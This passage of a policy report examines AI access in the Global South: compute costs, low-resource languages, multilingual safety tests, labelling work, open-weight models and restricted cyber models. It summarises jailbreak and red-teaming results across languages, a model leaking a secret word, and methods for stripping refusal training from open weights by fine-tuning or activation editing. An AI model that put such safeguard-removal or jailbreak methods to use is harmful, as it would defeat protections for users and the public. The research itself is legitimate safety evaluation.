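Sharing a cluster keeps chips from sitting idle. Tsado and Lee argue that $1 million spent on GPUs in Africa would serve 15 start-ups for ten hours a day over five years, whereas the same sum spent on cloud computing would serve ten for five hours a day over two years. If each start-up gets an eight-chip machine, the African cluster needs seven machines running almost around the clock. That leaves about $143,000 per machine, which might cover the hardware but probably not five years of electricity, repairs and staff as well. If these tripled the total cost, an hour on one machine would cost about $11. Eight rented H100s cost $21 an hour but do perhaps twice as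 much work. Sharing may still be a good choice, but its advantage over renting is much smaller than Tsado and Lee suggest.

Meeting Africa's shortage of computing power would cost relatively little. African researchers and small firms will lack about 7 million GPU hours for training models over three years, according to the World Economic Forum. At $2.65 an hour, that would cost $18.6 million, less than a tenth of what Kenya has spent on surveillance technology. Cheaper compute would surely increase demand, so the real need is larger, but demand would have to grow a great deal before the cost became unaffordable.

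Some of the hardware is already in Africa. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, plans to install 12,000 GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Spheron reports that 3,000 were operating in South Africa by mid-2026, but that business customers had already reserved all of them. Those 3,000 could supply the missing 7 million GPU-hours in 97 days. A country can evidently host thousands of GPUs while its universities have none, unless someone sets aside hours for research or pays for them.

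Steibel proposed an alliance modelled on Gavi, which pools money from many countries and donors to buy vaccines. According to Digital Watch, he described three groups: one to manage the money, one to decide what to buy and one to decide who gets it. Buying together might well lower prices, but demand for compute is much harder to forecast than demand for vaccines, which health ministries can predict from the number of births. Chips also lose value every year, so an alliance might do better to rent computing time than to buy hardware. At the same session, a Canadian official announced $10 million for a compute network, in partnership with Britain. If all of it were spent on rental at Spheron's price, it would buy 3.8 million hours, more than half of the African shortfall.

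National data centres are much more expensive, and the case for them rests more on economic growth and control than on testing. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* recommends that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund give AI infrastructure the priority that ports and roads once had. But a port can serve for decades, whereas about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on hardware that lasts six years.

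Many governments could not easily afford to replace it. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that public debt is already high in much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Writing for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, he recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI productively. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $194 billion through bonds in the first half of 2026, and The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026) suggests that this borrowing could also make loans more expensive for poor countries. That is plausible, but the article does not estimate the size of the effect.

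Nageswaran and Poojari, writing about India, describe the hidden costs of hosting data centres. The host country supplies land, subsidised power and water, and local banks may lend to the developer. If the foreign tenant leaves when its chips are out of date, the banks and the electricity company bear the losses. The host country gains few jobs in return, as a typical facility in Virginia has about 50 full-time staff. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* reports that Trinidad and Tobago's government promised more than 5,000 jobs from its new data centres. That figure is hard to believe unless most of the jobs are in construction.

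Cheap electricity is not much of an advantage either. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), models the cost of producing compute in 85 countries and finds differences of only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware is the largest cost and its price is much the same everywhere. Foreign customers can easily give up a saving of that size for stable regulation and a power contract they trust. The model is about exports, though, and a government may have good reason to keep tax or payments records at home even if it never sells compute abroad. Nageswaran and Poojari note that such work needs far less capacity than the giant facilities now on offer. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021, whereas the timetable for a much larger project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 is still shifting, according to the World Economic Forum.

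In India, private companies own the GPUs offered under the IndiaAI Mission, and the government pays part of the price when researchers and start-ups rent them. In 2025 the government reported more than 38,000 GPUs at an average price of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. *Scarcity is driving AI innovation outside Silicon Valley* reports that one Indian company, Yotta, supplies over half of the mission's compute, and that Bhashini, a public translation service, moved to Yotta from foreign cloud companies.

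Bhashini now depends on an Indian supplier, which depends on Nvidia. Brookings (2026) considers some dependence unavoidable and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it relies on others, uses several suppliers and makes sure it can move its systems between them. A testing laboratory can do much of this by keeping its prompts and software in a form that runs on any cloud. Malawi could not match India's budget, but it could copy the subsidy on a small scale. At Spheron's price, $50,000 a year would buy nearly 19,000 GPU hours, enough to run two chips all year.

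## Data and languages

Even if a laboratory in Malawi rented two chips all year, it would have little Chichewa text to train a model on. A language model learns from text which words belong together, so it handles a language badly if its training data contains little of that language. Wikipedia, a common source of training data, has about seven million articles in English but only a few hundred in Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers. In such a language, a model misunderstands more and applies its English safety training less reliably, and often no test exists to detect either problem.

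### How antibiotics became insecticides

The United Nations panel cites a Tigrinya translation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides" from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Half came from World Health Organization documents and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes. Native speakers graded each translation for accuracy and clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the grades.

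Google Translate made this mistake consistently, and one note said the hospital was sending the patient home with insecticide to swallow. Other translations omitted the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing" and left the drug name, amoxicillin, out of a prescription that still gave the dose. An Amharic note about weaning a patient off a medicine referred to cutting off breasts.

Nigatu and colleagues suspect that a shortage of medical text causes the errors. General writing often uses "mass" for a collection of things but rarely for a lump in the body, so the software picks the wrong sense. They did not test this by adding medical text, and it doesn't explain some errors, such as the change of 5 pounds into 5 kilograms.

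In both languages, more than 17 per cent of the mistranslations in physician–patient sentences could lead to high clinical risk. Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences that would show a wide range of errors, so everyday notes are probably translated better. But a careful nurse can't do much about the errors that remain, because rewording the English, or translating through a related language first, removed some mistakes and introduced others.

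AI systems can give better results in a language when people have worked on supporting it. The United Nations panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to a clinical support application that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, although this does not show that the application is accurate.

### Why safety training carries over badly

Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests largely by training it towards answers that people rate highly. Most of the training material is in English. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that such training cuts harmful output by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of data but by only 20 per cent in languages with little. A likely reason is that the model has learned to recognise harmful intent partly from English wording, so it can miss the same intent in Igala, a Nigerian language.

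*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models with 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models refused harmful requests less often in the two Nigerian languages. In Yoruba, some of the apparent safety came from models not understanding the question. That safety disappears as a model's Yoruba improves, so a developer who improves it without also extending the safety training could make the model more dangerous.

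*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers (9.3 per cent) to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The scores are less certain, because software translated the prompts and a small AI model that works better in English judged the answers.

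The same study contrasts its 9.3 per cent with the 79 per cent that Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and attributes the difference to two more years of multilingual safety training. The gap may well have shrunk, but comparing these figures can't show by how much, because the 2023 figure counted a request as a failure if GPT-4 answered it harmfully in any of several languages, whereas the newer one is an average over single answers from a different model. On general performance, the United Nations panel cites recent studies in which the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing.

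Many languages have no such measurements. According to *LSR*, Igala appears in no major multilingual benchmark, so a developer could release a model that fails in Igala without seeing the failure in its benchmark results. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness, partly to help researchers decide which languages to add to safety tests.

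A modest amount of the right data can help a good deal. *AfriGuard* describes a small filter of 270 million parameters, trained on examples of safe and unsafe text in English and African languages. The filter was competitive with ShieldGemma, a general filter about 33 times its size, and a clinic could run it on an ordinary computer. It still worked better in English than in the African languages.

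### The joint test in ten languages

The largest official comparison comes from the international network of AI safety institutes. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's institute led the work and ran the models.

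Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, which try to make the model ignore its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations, though a few languages received only part of the set. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then judged the same answers, and their judgements overrode the model's where the two differed.

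Vij and colleagues found that, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable, but did not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Results were worst for jailbreaking, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese and Korean have plenty of text. In privacy, English scored 8 per cent below the best other language for one model and 14 per cent below for the other.

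Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers and found that some mixed Kiswahili with English or were entirely in English, while others repeated the prompt or answered a different question. When asked what to do after someone hacks an online tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions. Sometimes a model gave part of a harmful answer in Kiswahili before refusing, whereas the English reply had refused outright. One model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it in the same reply. The two models' scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan ministry's choice of model could matter more than the average gap between Kiswahili and English.

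The AI judge did worst where a model attached a warning to harmful advice. It accepted an answer about testing a named person's hair for DNA because the answer recommended getting legal advice, while the human annotator rejected the answer because it helped with the request. Of 800 Japanese answers from the two models, annotators found 111 unacceptable, and the judge had passed 59 of those. A laboratory that saves months of salary by scoring with a model may therefore miss about half the failures.

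In Kiswahili the judge and the annotators disagreed in no more than 5 per cent of cases, compared with 18.9 per cent in Japanese. The low rate in Kiswahili may not mean the judge was accurate, because annotators could see its verdicts, which may have influenced them. The judge also marked a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

Vij and colleagues call the results indicative. They ran the tests only once in most languages, had few annotators, and used models from 2024. The prompts were mostly translations, and some still contained Japanese celebrities or English names. The United Nations panel notes that a scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and a local language, which a translated American prompt about credit cards wouldn't test for. Kiswahili is also among the best-documented African languages, so results for the others are probably worse.

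### Why the same message costs more

Before a model reads a message, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, the units that providers bill for. Developers commonly build the tokeniser's vocabulary from a sample of text, starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the adjacent pairs that occur most often. A common English word such as "medicine" becomes one token. A Telugu word that was rare in the sample stays split into several tokens, and because computers normally store each Telugu character as three bytes, a single character can take up to three tokens.

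When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages, with its old and new tokenisers. The table applies the ratios between these counts to a patient summary that takes 2,000 tokens in English, at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

| Tokeniser | Language | Tokens in the greeting | Tokens in the summary | Cost of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
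| GPT-4 | English | 27 | 2,000 | 2.0 cents |
| GPT-4 | Telugu | 159 | 11,778 | 11.8 cents |
| GPT-4o | English | 24 | 1,778 | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-4o | Telugu | 45 | 3,333 | 3.3 cents |

Tokens also fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. GPT-4's first standard version had a window of 8,192 tokens. The English summary used about a quarter of it, but the Telugu summary did not fit. When text exceeds the window, software often drops the oldest part, which in a medical conversation might include the patient's drug allergy.

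The new tokeniser reduced the number of tokens needed for Telugu text from almost six times the English count to less than twice. Newer models also have far larger context windows, so running out of space is a much smaller problem than it was. But Telugu has more than 80 million speakers in a country that AI companies want as a market, and OpenAI's list included no indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that token counts for the same text differed by up to 15 times between languages. Languages written in the Latin alphabet, such as Hausa, usually need fewer extra tokens than those with their own script.

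Researchers can build a tokeniser for their own language. In *English–Tigrinya Machine Translation Model*, Teklehaymanot, Gidey and Nejdl (2025) made one for Tigrinya and used it to adapt a small translation model. But a user of a commercial chatbot can't swap its tokeniser, because the model learned from text divided by the original one.

### Masakhane and Bhashini

The world has more than 7,000 languages. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of them already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved. Data for these languages is scarce partly because too few people have the time and money to collect it.

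Masakhane, a network of African language researchers whose isiZulu name means roughly "we build together", began in 2019 with volunteers. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) describes how translators, linguists and programmers, many without formal training in the field, produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. Native speakers evaluated the output for about a third of them, so people who could recognize a bad translation were able to help decide how to measure quality.

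The volunteers had to use whatever text existed. Many early models were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications in more than 300 languages. A model trained on religious magazines learns little about subjects such as antibiotics. The collection later went offline because the publisher's terms did not allow this use.

Masakhane's researchers also found that data in one African language can improve models for another. In *MasakhaNER 2.0*, David Adelani and colleagues (2022) trained models to pick out names of people and places in 20 African languages. A model trained on the most suitable other language scored on average 14 points higher than one trained on English. Data from related languages doesn't help with every task, as the failed attempts to improve medical translation show, but a well-chosen collection in one language may improve models for neighbouring languages.

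Speech matters more than text for people who can't read easily. In 2025 the African Next Voices project released about 9,000 hours of recordings in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or about $244 an hour. At the same rate, recording 500 hours in each of 100 more languages would cost $12.2 million. An AI company could easily afford that, though it would be a large sum for volunteers.

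The Indian government pays for much of this work. Its translation service, Bhashini, began in 2022 and aims to cover the country's 22 officially recognised languages. Volunteers can record, translate and check sentences through a website called Bhasha Daan, or "language donation". Universities use such data to build models, which government departments connect to their services. In 2023, one public research group released IndicTrans2, a translation model for all 22 languages. Its training data contained about 230 million sentence pairs, but people translated only 644,000 of these for the collection. Software found or generated most of the rest, and smaller languages such as Santali had a tiny share.

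Jugalbandi, a chatbot launched in 2023, uses Bhashini to let people ask questions over WhatsApp in their own languages. When a villager asks about a pension, Bhashini translates her question into English, a language model finds an answer, and Bhashini translates it back. People can then use a strong English model that they otherwise could not, but a translation error in either direction can change the answer, and the villager has no easy way to notice. The government counts billions of requests to Bhashini, which shows demand but is little evidence of accuracy.

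### Pay and conditions in data labelling

To train a safety filter, people have to read examples of text and label the harmful ones. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that people in the Global South do much of the world's labelling but have little control over how it is used.

In January 2023 Time magazine reported on Kenyans who had labelled text for OpenAI through Sama, the contractor that also employed Facebook's moderators in Nairobi. They read descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, of which the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama said that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. Several workers told Time that the material had left them mentally scarred. Filters generally work less well in African languages, so this one probably protected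 English speakers better than Kiswahili speakers.

Labellers who work through online platforms often have less security than Sama's employees. In 2023, The Washington Post interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled their payments. Freelancers had little recourse when this happened. The sample can't show how common the problem was among the platform's many thousands of workers.

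Higher pay is possible. Karya, an Indian non-profit organisation, pays people about $5 an hour to record and label speech in Indian languages, and promises to pay them again whenever it resells the data. Time reported in 2023 that the hourly rate was nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Karya caps each person's earnings to spread the work among more people, so the work is a useful supplement to an income but not a career.

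Poor working conditions for labellers may also affect safety directly, because judging harm can take more than one reading. In the joint test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful, and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Labellers paid a few cents per item have good reason to read each one only once.

### Publishing data or keeping control

Most researchers publish language data under licences that let anyone reuse it. Teklehaymanot and colleagues released their Tigrinya model this way, so a student in Mekelle and a large American company can both use it without paying. Open release is the quickest way to improve the models people already use. A company that earns little from Tigrinya speakers is unlikely to pay for Tigrinya data, but may train on it if it is free.

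The objection is that speakers do the work while others sell the product. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, made the best-known attempt to prevent this. In 2018 it asked the community to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and declined to sell them to an American company. Under its licence, the broadcaster is a guardian of the data and grants access only for projects that benefit Māori. New Zealand is outside the Global South, but African groups have faced the same choice.

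Researchers at the University of Pretoria helped draft the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which sets different terms for different users. People in Africa and other developing countries can use the data much as they would under an ordinary open licence, while users in rich countries must agree to return some benefit to the community. The South African company Lelapa AI and its partners wrote the Esethu licence for a collection of isiXhosa speech. It is meant to use income from outside companies to fund the recording of more speech.

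These licences are hard to enforce. A community can rarely prove that a finished model was trained on its recordings, and courts are still deciding when a developer may train on published material without permission. Te Hiku Media had kept its own recordings private, but OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, its speech recognition model, listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio gathered from the internet. Te Hiku Media objected that nobody had asked Māori.

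The community also needs an organisation that can represent it. Te Hiku Media answers to a handful of tribes in the far north of New Zealand, but Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no organisation could plausibly sign a contract or share out a payment for all of them. A payment of $10 million divided evenly among 50 million people would give each person 20 cents, so the money would do more good as a fund for schools, recordings or tests.

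A fee might also leave speakers worse off. If a developer expects to earn less from Dholuo than the data costs, it will leave Dholuo out, and a Kenyan who asks for medical advice in it will get a worse answer. For small languages, this risk seems greater than the loss of licence income, which would be low anyway. The balance is different for large languages such as Hausa or Bengali, whose speakers are a market worth paying for, and for sacred or personal recordings that a community doesn't want strangers to use at any price.

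Test questions need more protection than training data. The United Nations panel warns that models can memorise published answers, so evaluators increasingly keep their test sets private. A Kenyan group could publish thousands of hours of Kiswahili speech and hold back a few hundred questions about mobile-money fraud or children's medicine. Publishing those questions would add almost nothing to a model's training, but a good score on them would no longer show that the model was safe.

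## Open models and restricted models

What outsiders can learn about a model, change in it or rely on depends largely on how much of it the developer releases. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model has memorised the answers to a Kiswahili safety test would have to search its training data to check, but most developers keep that data private.

### From a chat service to full release

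A chat service such as ChatGPT gives outsiders the least access to a model. API access and open weights each give them more, and a full release also includes the training data and training code.

| | Chat service | API access | Open weights | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | By hand | In bulk | In bulk | In bulk |
| Repeat a test on an unchanged version | No | For a time | Yes | Yes |
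| Adapt to a language | Only through instructions | Sometimes, on the provider's machines | Yes | Yes, with the option of retraining |
| Inspect internals | No | No | Yes | Yes, and the training data |
| Run offline | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep it if the provider withdraws | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A ministry can't test a chat service reliably, because the provider may change the model or its hidden instructions from one day to the next. API providers usually offer dated versions that stay the same, but eventually retire them. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them, but it had no obligation to.

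Some providers also let API customers tune a model. The customer uploads examples, perhaps a clinic's notes in Hausa, and the tuned model stays on the provider's machines. When the provider retires the base model, the customer has to tune another one.

A downloaded model doesn't change, so a laboratory in Kampala could rerun this year's test in five years and compare the results. A hospital could keep using the model when its internet connection fails. But researchers can't tell from the weights alone what text a model was trained on. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a model that covers more than 1,000 languages, in full, including its training data. A Nigerian researcher can look up how much Hausa the data contains and check whether her test questions appear in it. She could also retrain the model, though few institutions anywhere could pay for that, and fully released models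 have generally been less capable than the best open-weight ones.

The United Nations panel finds that most countries depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Open weights make inspection possible, but someone in the country still has to know how to do it.

### The argument for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that safety work requires testing and modifying models, and that developers who control access can turn away the people whose languages and institutions they know least. Anyone with the weights can do this work without asking permission or paying to train a model from scratch. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer told India's AI summit in February 2026 that open models are like Linux, the free operating system that runs much of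 the internet, in that everyone can build on the same core and adapt it locally.

Comparing open models to Linux overstates how open they are. A programmer in Lagos can read the Linux code line by line, and if she finds a mistake, her correction may go into the next version. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way, and Meta and Alibaba each decide alone what goes into their next models.

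Local adaptation does work, though. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, tuned Meta's Llama in Kiswahili to help answer text messages from pregnant women and new mothers. Another speaker at the summit pointed to SEA-LION, a family of models that a Singaporean programme makes by adapting open models to Southeast Asian languages. The programme built earlier versions on American models and in November 2025 released one built on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. The programme holds its own training data, so it can change suppliers without starting over.

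The 2025 Brookings essay on African safety researchers raises doubts about whether openness is enough. The first concern it raises is that developers alone decide what to share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African researcher in AI alignment, told its author that he met scepticism when he asked for access to models. The essay counts API access and staged releases as forms of "open-access AI", and the complaint is strongest for these, since anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 without asking.

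A developer can also stop releasing weights. The essay cites OpenAI and the French company Mistral as examples of retreat from openness. Both have since released open-weight models, OpenAI in August 2025 and Mistral in December 2025, but African researchers had no more influence over these releases than over the earlier retreat.

Licences can change from one version to the next. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images excluded developers in the European Union, and Meta could exclude Kenyans from future versions. Such a change need not affect copies that people already have. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence with no expiry date, so a ministry that uses it could keep it even if DeepSeek restricted later versions, and would miss only the improvements. Missing them would matter more over time, as medical guidelines change and attackers get better tools.

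The most serious objection to running open models locally is the hardware required. Besides the shortage of GPUs, the essay cites an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan African countries, compared with one in North America. A blackout cuts off an API user too, but someone who runs a model locally needs backup power for the GPU as well as the laptop. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer has, but small models were the ones that gave poor answers in the Hausa clinical study. A clinic may therefore have to choose between running a weak model itself and depending on a provider for a strong one.

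According to the essay, donors pay for AI in health, farming and schools but rarely for safety research, which could be presented to them as protection for those projects. For example, a ministry about to put an AI tutor in 2,000 schools has an obvious reason to pay for tests of how often the tutor gives students false information.

### Who uses open models, and how far they trail

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, though Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and had to infer much of this use indirectly. It attributed the higher use partly to DeepSeek's free chatbot and to promotion with partners such as Huawei. The chatbot runs on DeepSeek's own machines, so people who use it get none of the control that open weights give.

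A study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17 per cent of worldwide downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. Models from American developers made up about 16 per cent. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download the same model thousands of times while another downloads it once and serves a million people. There seems to be no public count of how many ministries or firms in the South run their own models.

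Chinese open models have had weaker safeguards than their American rivals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that, when testers used a common jailbreaking method, a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The difference is too large to dismiss just because the centre belongs to a government that wants countries to buy American AI. A ministry that adopts such a model would have to add its own filter.

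The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many tests. Its study of individual tests a year earlier found lags of 5 to 22 months. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and both predate the cyber models of 2026. Even a year's lag hardly matters for a chatbot that answers questions about crops, but the lag matters a great deal for software security because it is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can download a similar tool.

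### Removing safeguards from downloaded weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and less than $200. After they trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on examples of harmful requests and answers that complied, it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in two tests.

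In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a method that needs no such training. They ran harmful and harmless requests through 13 open chat models and recorded the average difference between the two in each model's internal activity. They then edited each model's weights so that it could no longer produce this pattern of difference. The edited models largely stopped refusing and otherwise worked much as before.

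A closed model is easier to repair than an open one, because a developer can't recall weights after releasing them. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, and could apply it to every user at once. The developer of an open model can release a safer version, but criminals can keep using the old one.

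Misuse may do the most damage where defences are weak. In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service and demanded a ransom. Doctors couldn't see patients' records or get test results, and hospitals cancelled operations (allAfrica, *Cybersecurity Is the Infrastructure Africa Is Forgetting to Build*, 2026). This happened before the capable cyber models of 2026 existed. A country with fewer laboratories and less money than South Africa would have recovered more slowly.

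INTERPOL's survey of police forces in 36 African countries found that AI was involved in 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026). Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. But these figures are weak evidence about the role of open-weight models, because a swindler can write a convincing message with any free chatbot. Mobile-money fraud was the most common kind of scam, and most of the observed deepfake frauds took small sums from individuals, according to Mondaq's *Cybercrime Threats To Africa In 2026*, a legal commentary on the survey.

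Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open models should count only the harm these models add to what closed models and ordinary tools already make possible. They found too little evidence to estimate this added harm for most kinds of misuse. Closed models aren't secure either. Anthropic itself suspects that no provider can currently make a model that fully resists jailbreaking.

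Developers could also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it, and their other abilities did not measurably decline. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt. The approach is also poorly suited to cybersecurity, because attacking a program takes mostly the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

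People who defend computer systems sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse their requests. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without safeguards. A hospital technician in Accra has the same problem and less chance of joining the programme.

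For translation, farming advice and most clinical work, the case for open weights seems clearly stronger, because clinics often lack adequate tools and criminals already have them. The case is different for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. If its weights became public before anyone had repaired those flaws, the countries slowest to update their computers, many of them in the South, would suffer most.

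### Who received Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. It argued that this would let them find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Nearly all of these early partners were probably in the United States and Britain.

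India asked for access to Mythos and wanted to run it at a secure site on its own territory. Its finance minister met the country's banks in April to discuss the threat from the model. *Mythos threat*, by Roy, Bhatia and Sen, reported in May that Anthropic had told Indian authorities that the US government would decide which countries could have it. In the meantime, Indian companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to repair their software, and the government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, tested Aadhaar, the national identity system.

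On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It named none of the countries, but the Financial Times did, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*:

- Australia, Canada and New Zealand
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- Japan and South Korea
- India

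India is the only one of these 14 countries in the Global South. Adding the United States and Britain makes 16, which would fit "more than 15", so the list may be complete. An unnamed Indian official told The Indian Express (*Project Glasswing*, 2026) that the recipients included CERT-In and the agency that protects critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not comment.

Anthropic chose organisations whose failure could be catastrophic, and estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a few hundred licences, and many of the partners supply software used in the South. But Malawi has about 22 million people, so an attack on its national payment system could not meet that standard, even if it severely harmed Malawians.

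Access also proved easy to lose. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to turn off both models for everyone. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so India's agencies could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the US government over access for its foreign partners.

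By late November, security teams could apply to use the newest version through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetting is likely to exclude more applicants than cost does. Anthropic doesn't publish which countries its accepted applicants come from.

### Who received OpenAI's cyber models

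OpenAI also began with close allies of the United States. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), in April 2026 the company demonstrated an earlier cyber model to American agencies and briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest level of cyber risk. Ordinary customers got Astra with its standard safeguards, while only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI declined to name the companies, according to Fortune (2026). Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, loosened the safeguards on several other models but not on Astra, according to the company's published access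 rules.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names some users of its cyber models: NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. OpenAI doesn't say that they have Astra's full functions. Ukraine is a middle-income country, but it was at war with Russia and had strong political support in Washington and Brussels. None of the named users is in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

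OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for cyber defenders with little money, such as water utilities and community banks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the programme lasts six months and starts in the United States before moving to "partner countries". A water company in Lusaka fits this description, but OpenAI had not said whether Zambia would be a partner.

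India is the only country in the Global South whose organisations are publicly known to have received restricted access from either company. Others in the South may well have access without publicity, since governments and individuals can apply to Daybreak and thousands of security professionals take part. Security agencies also have good reasons not to announce what tools they use.

### What reaches everyone else

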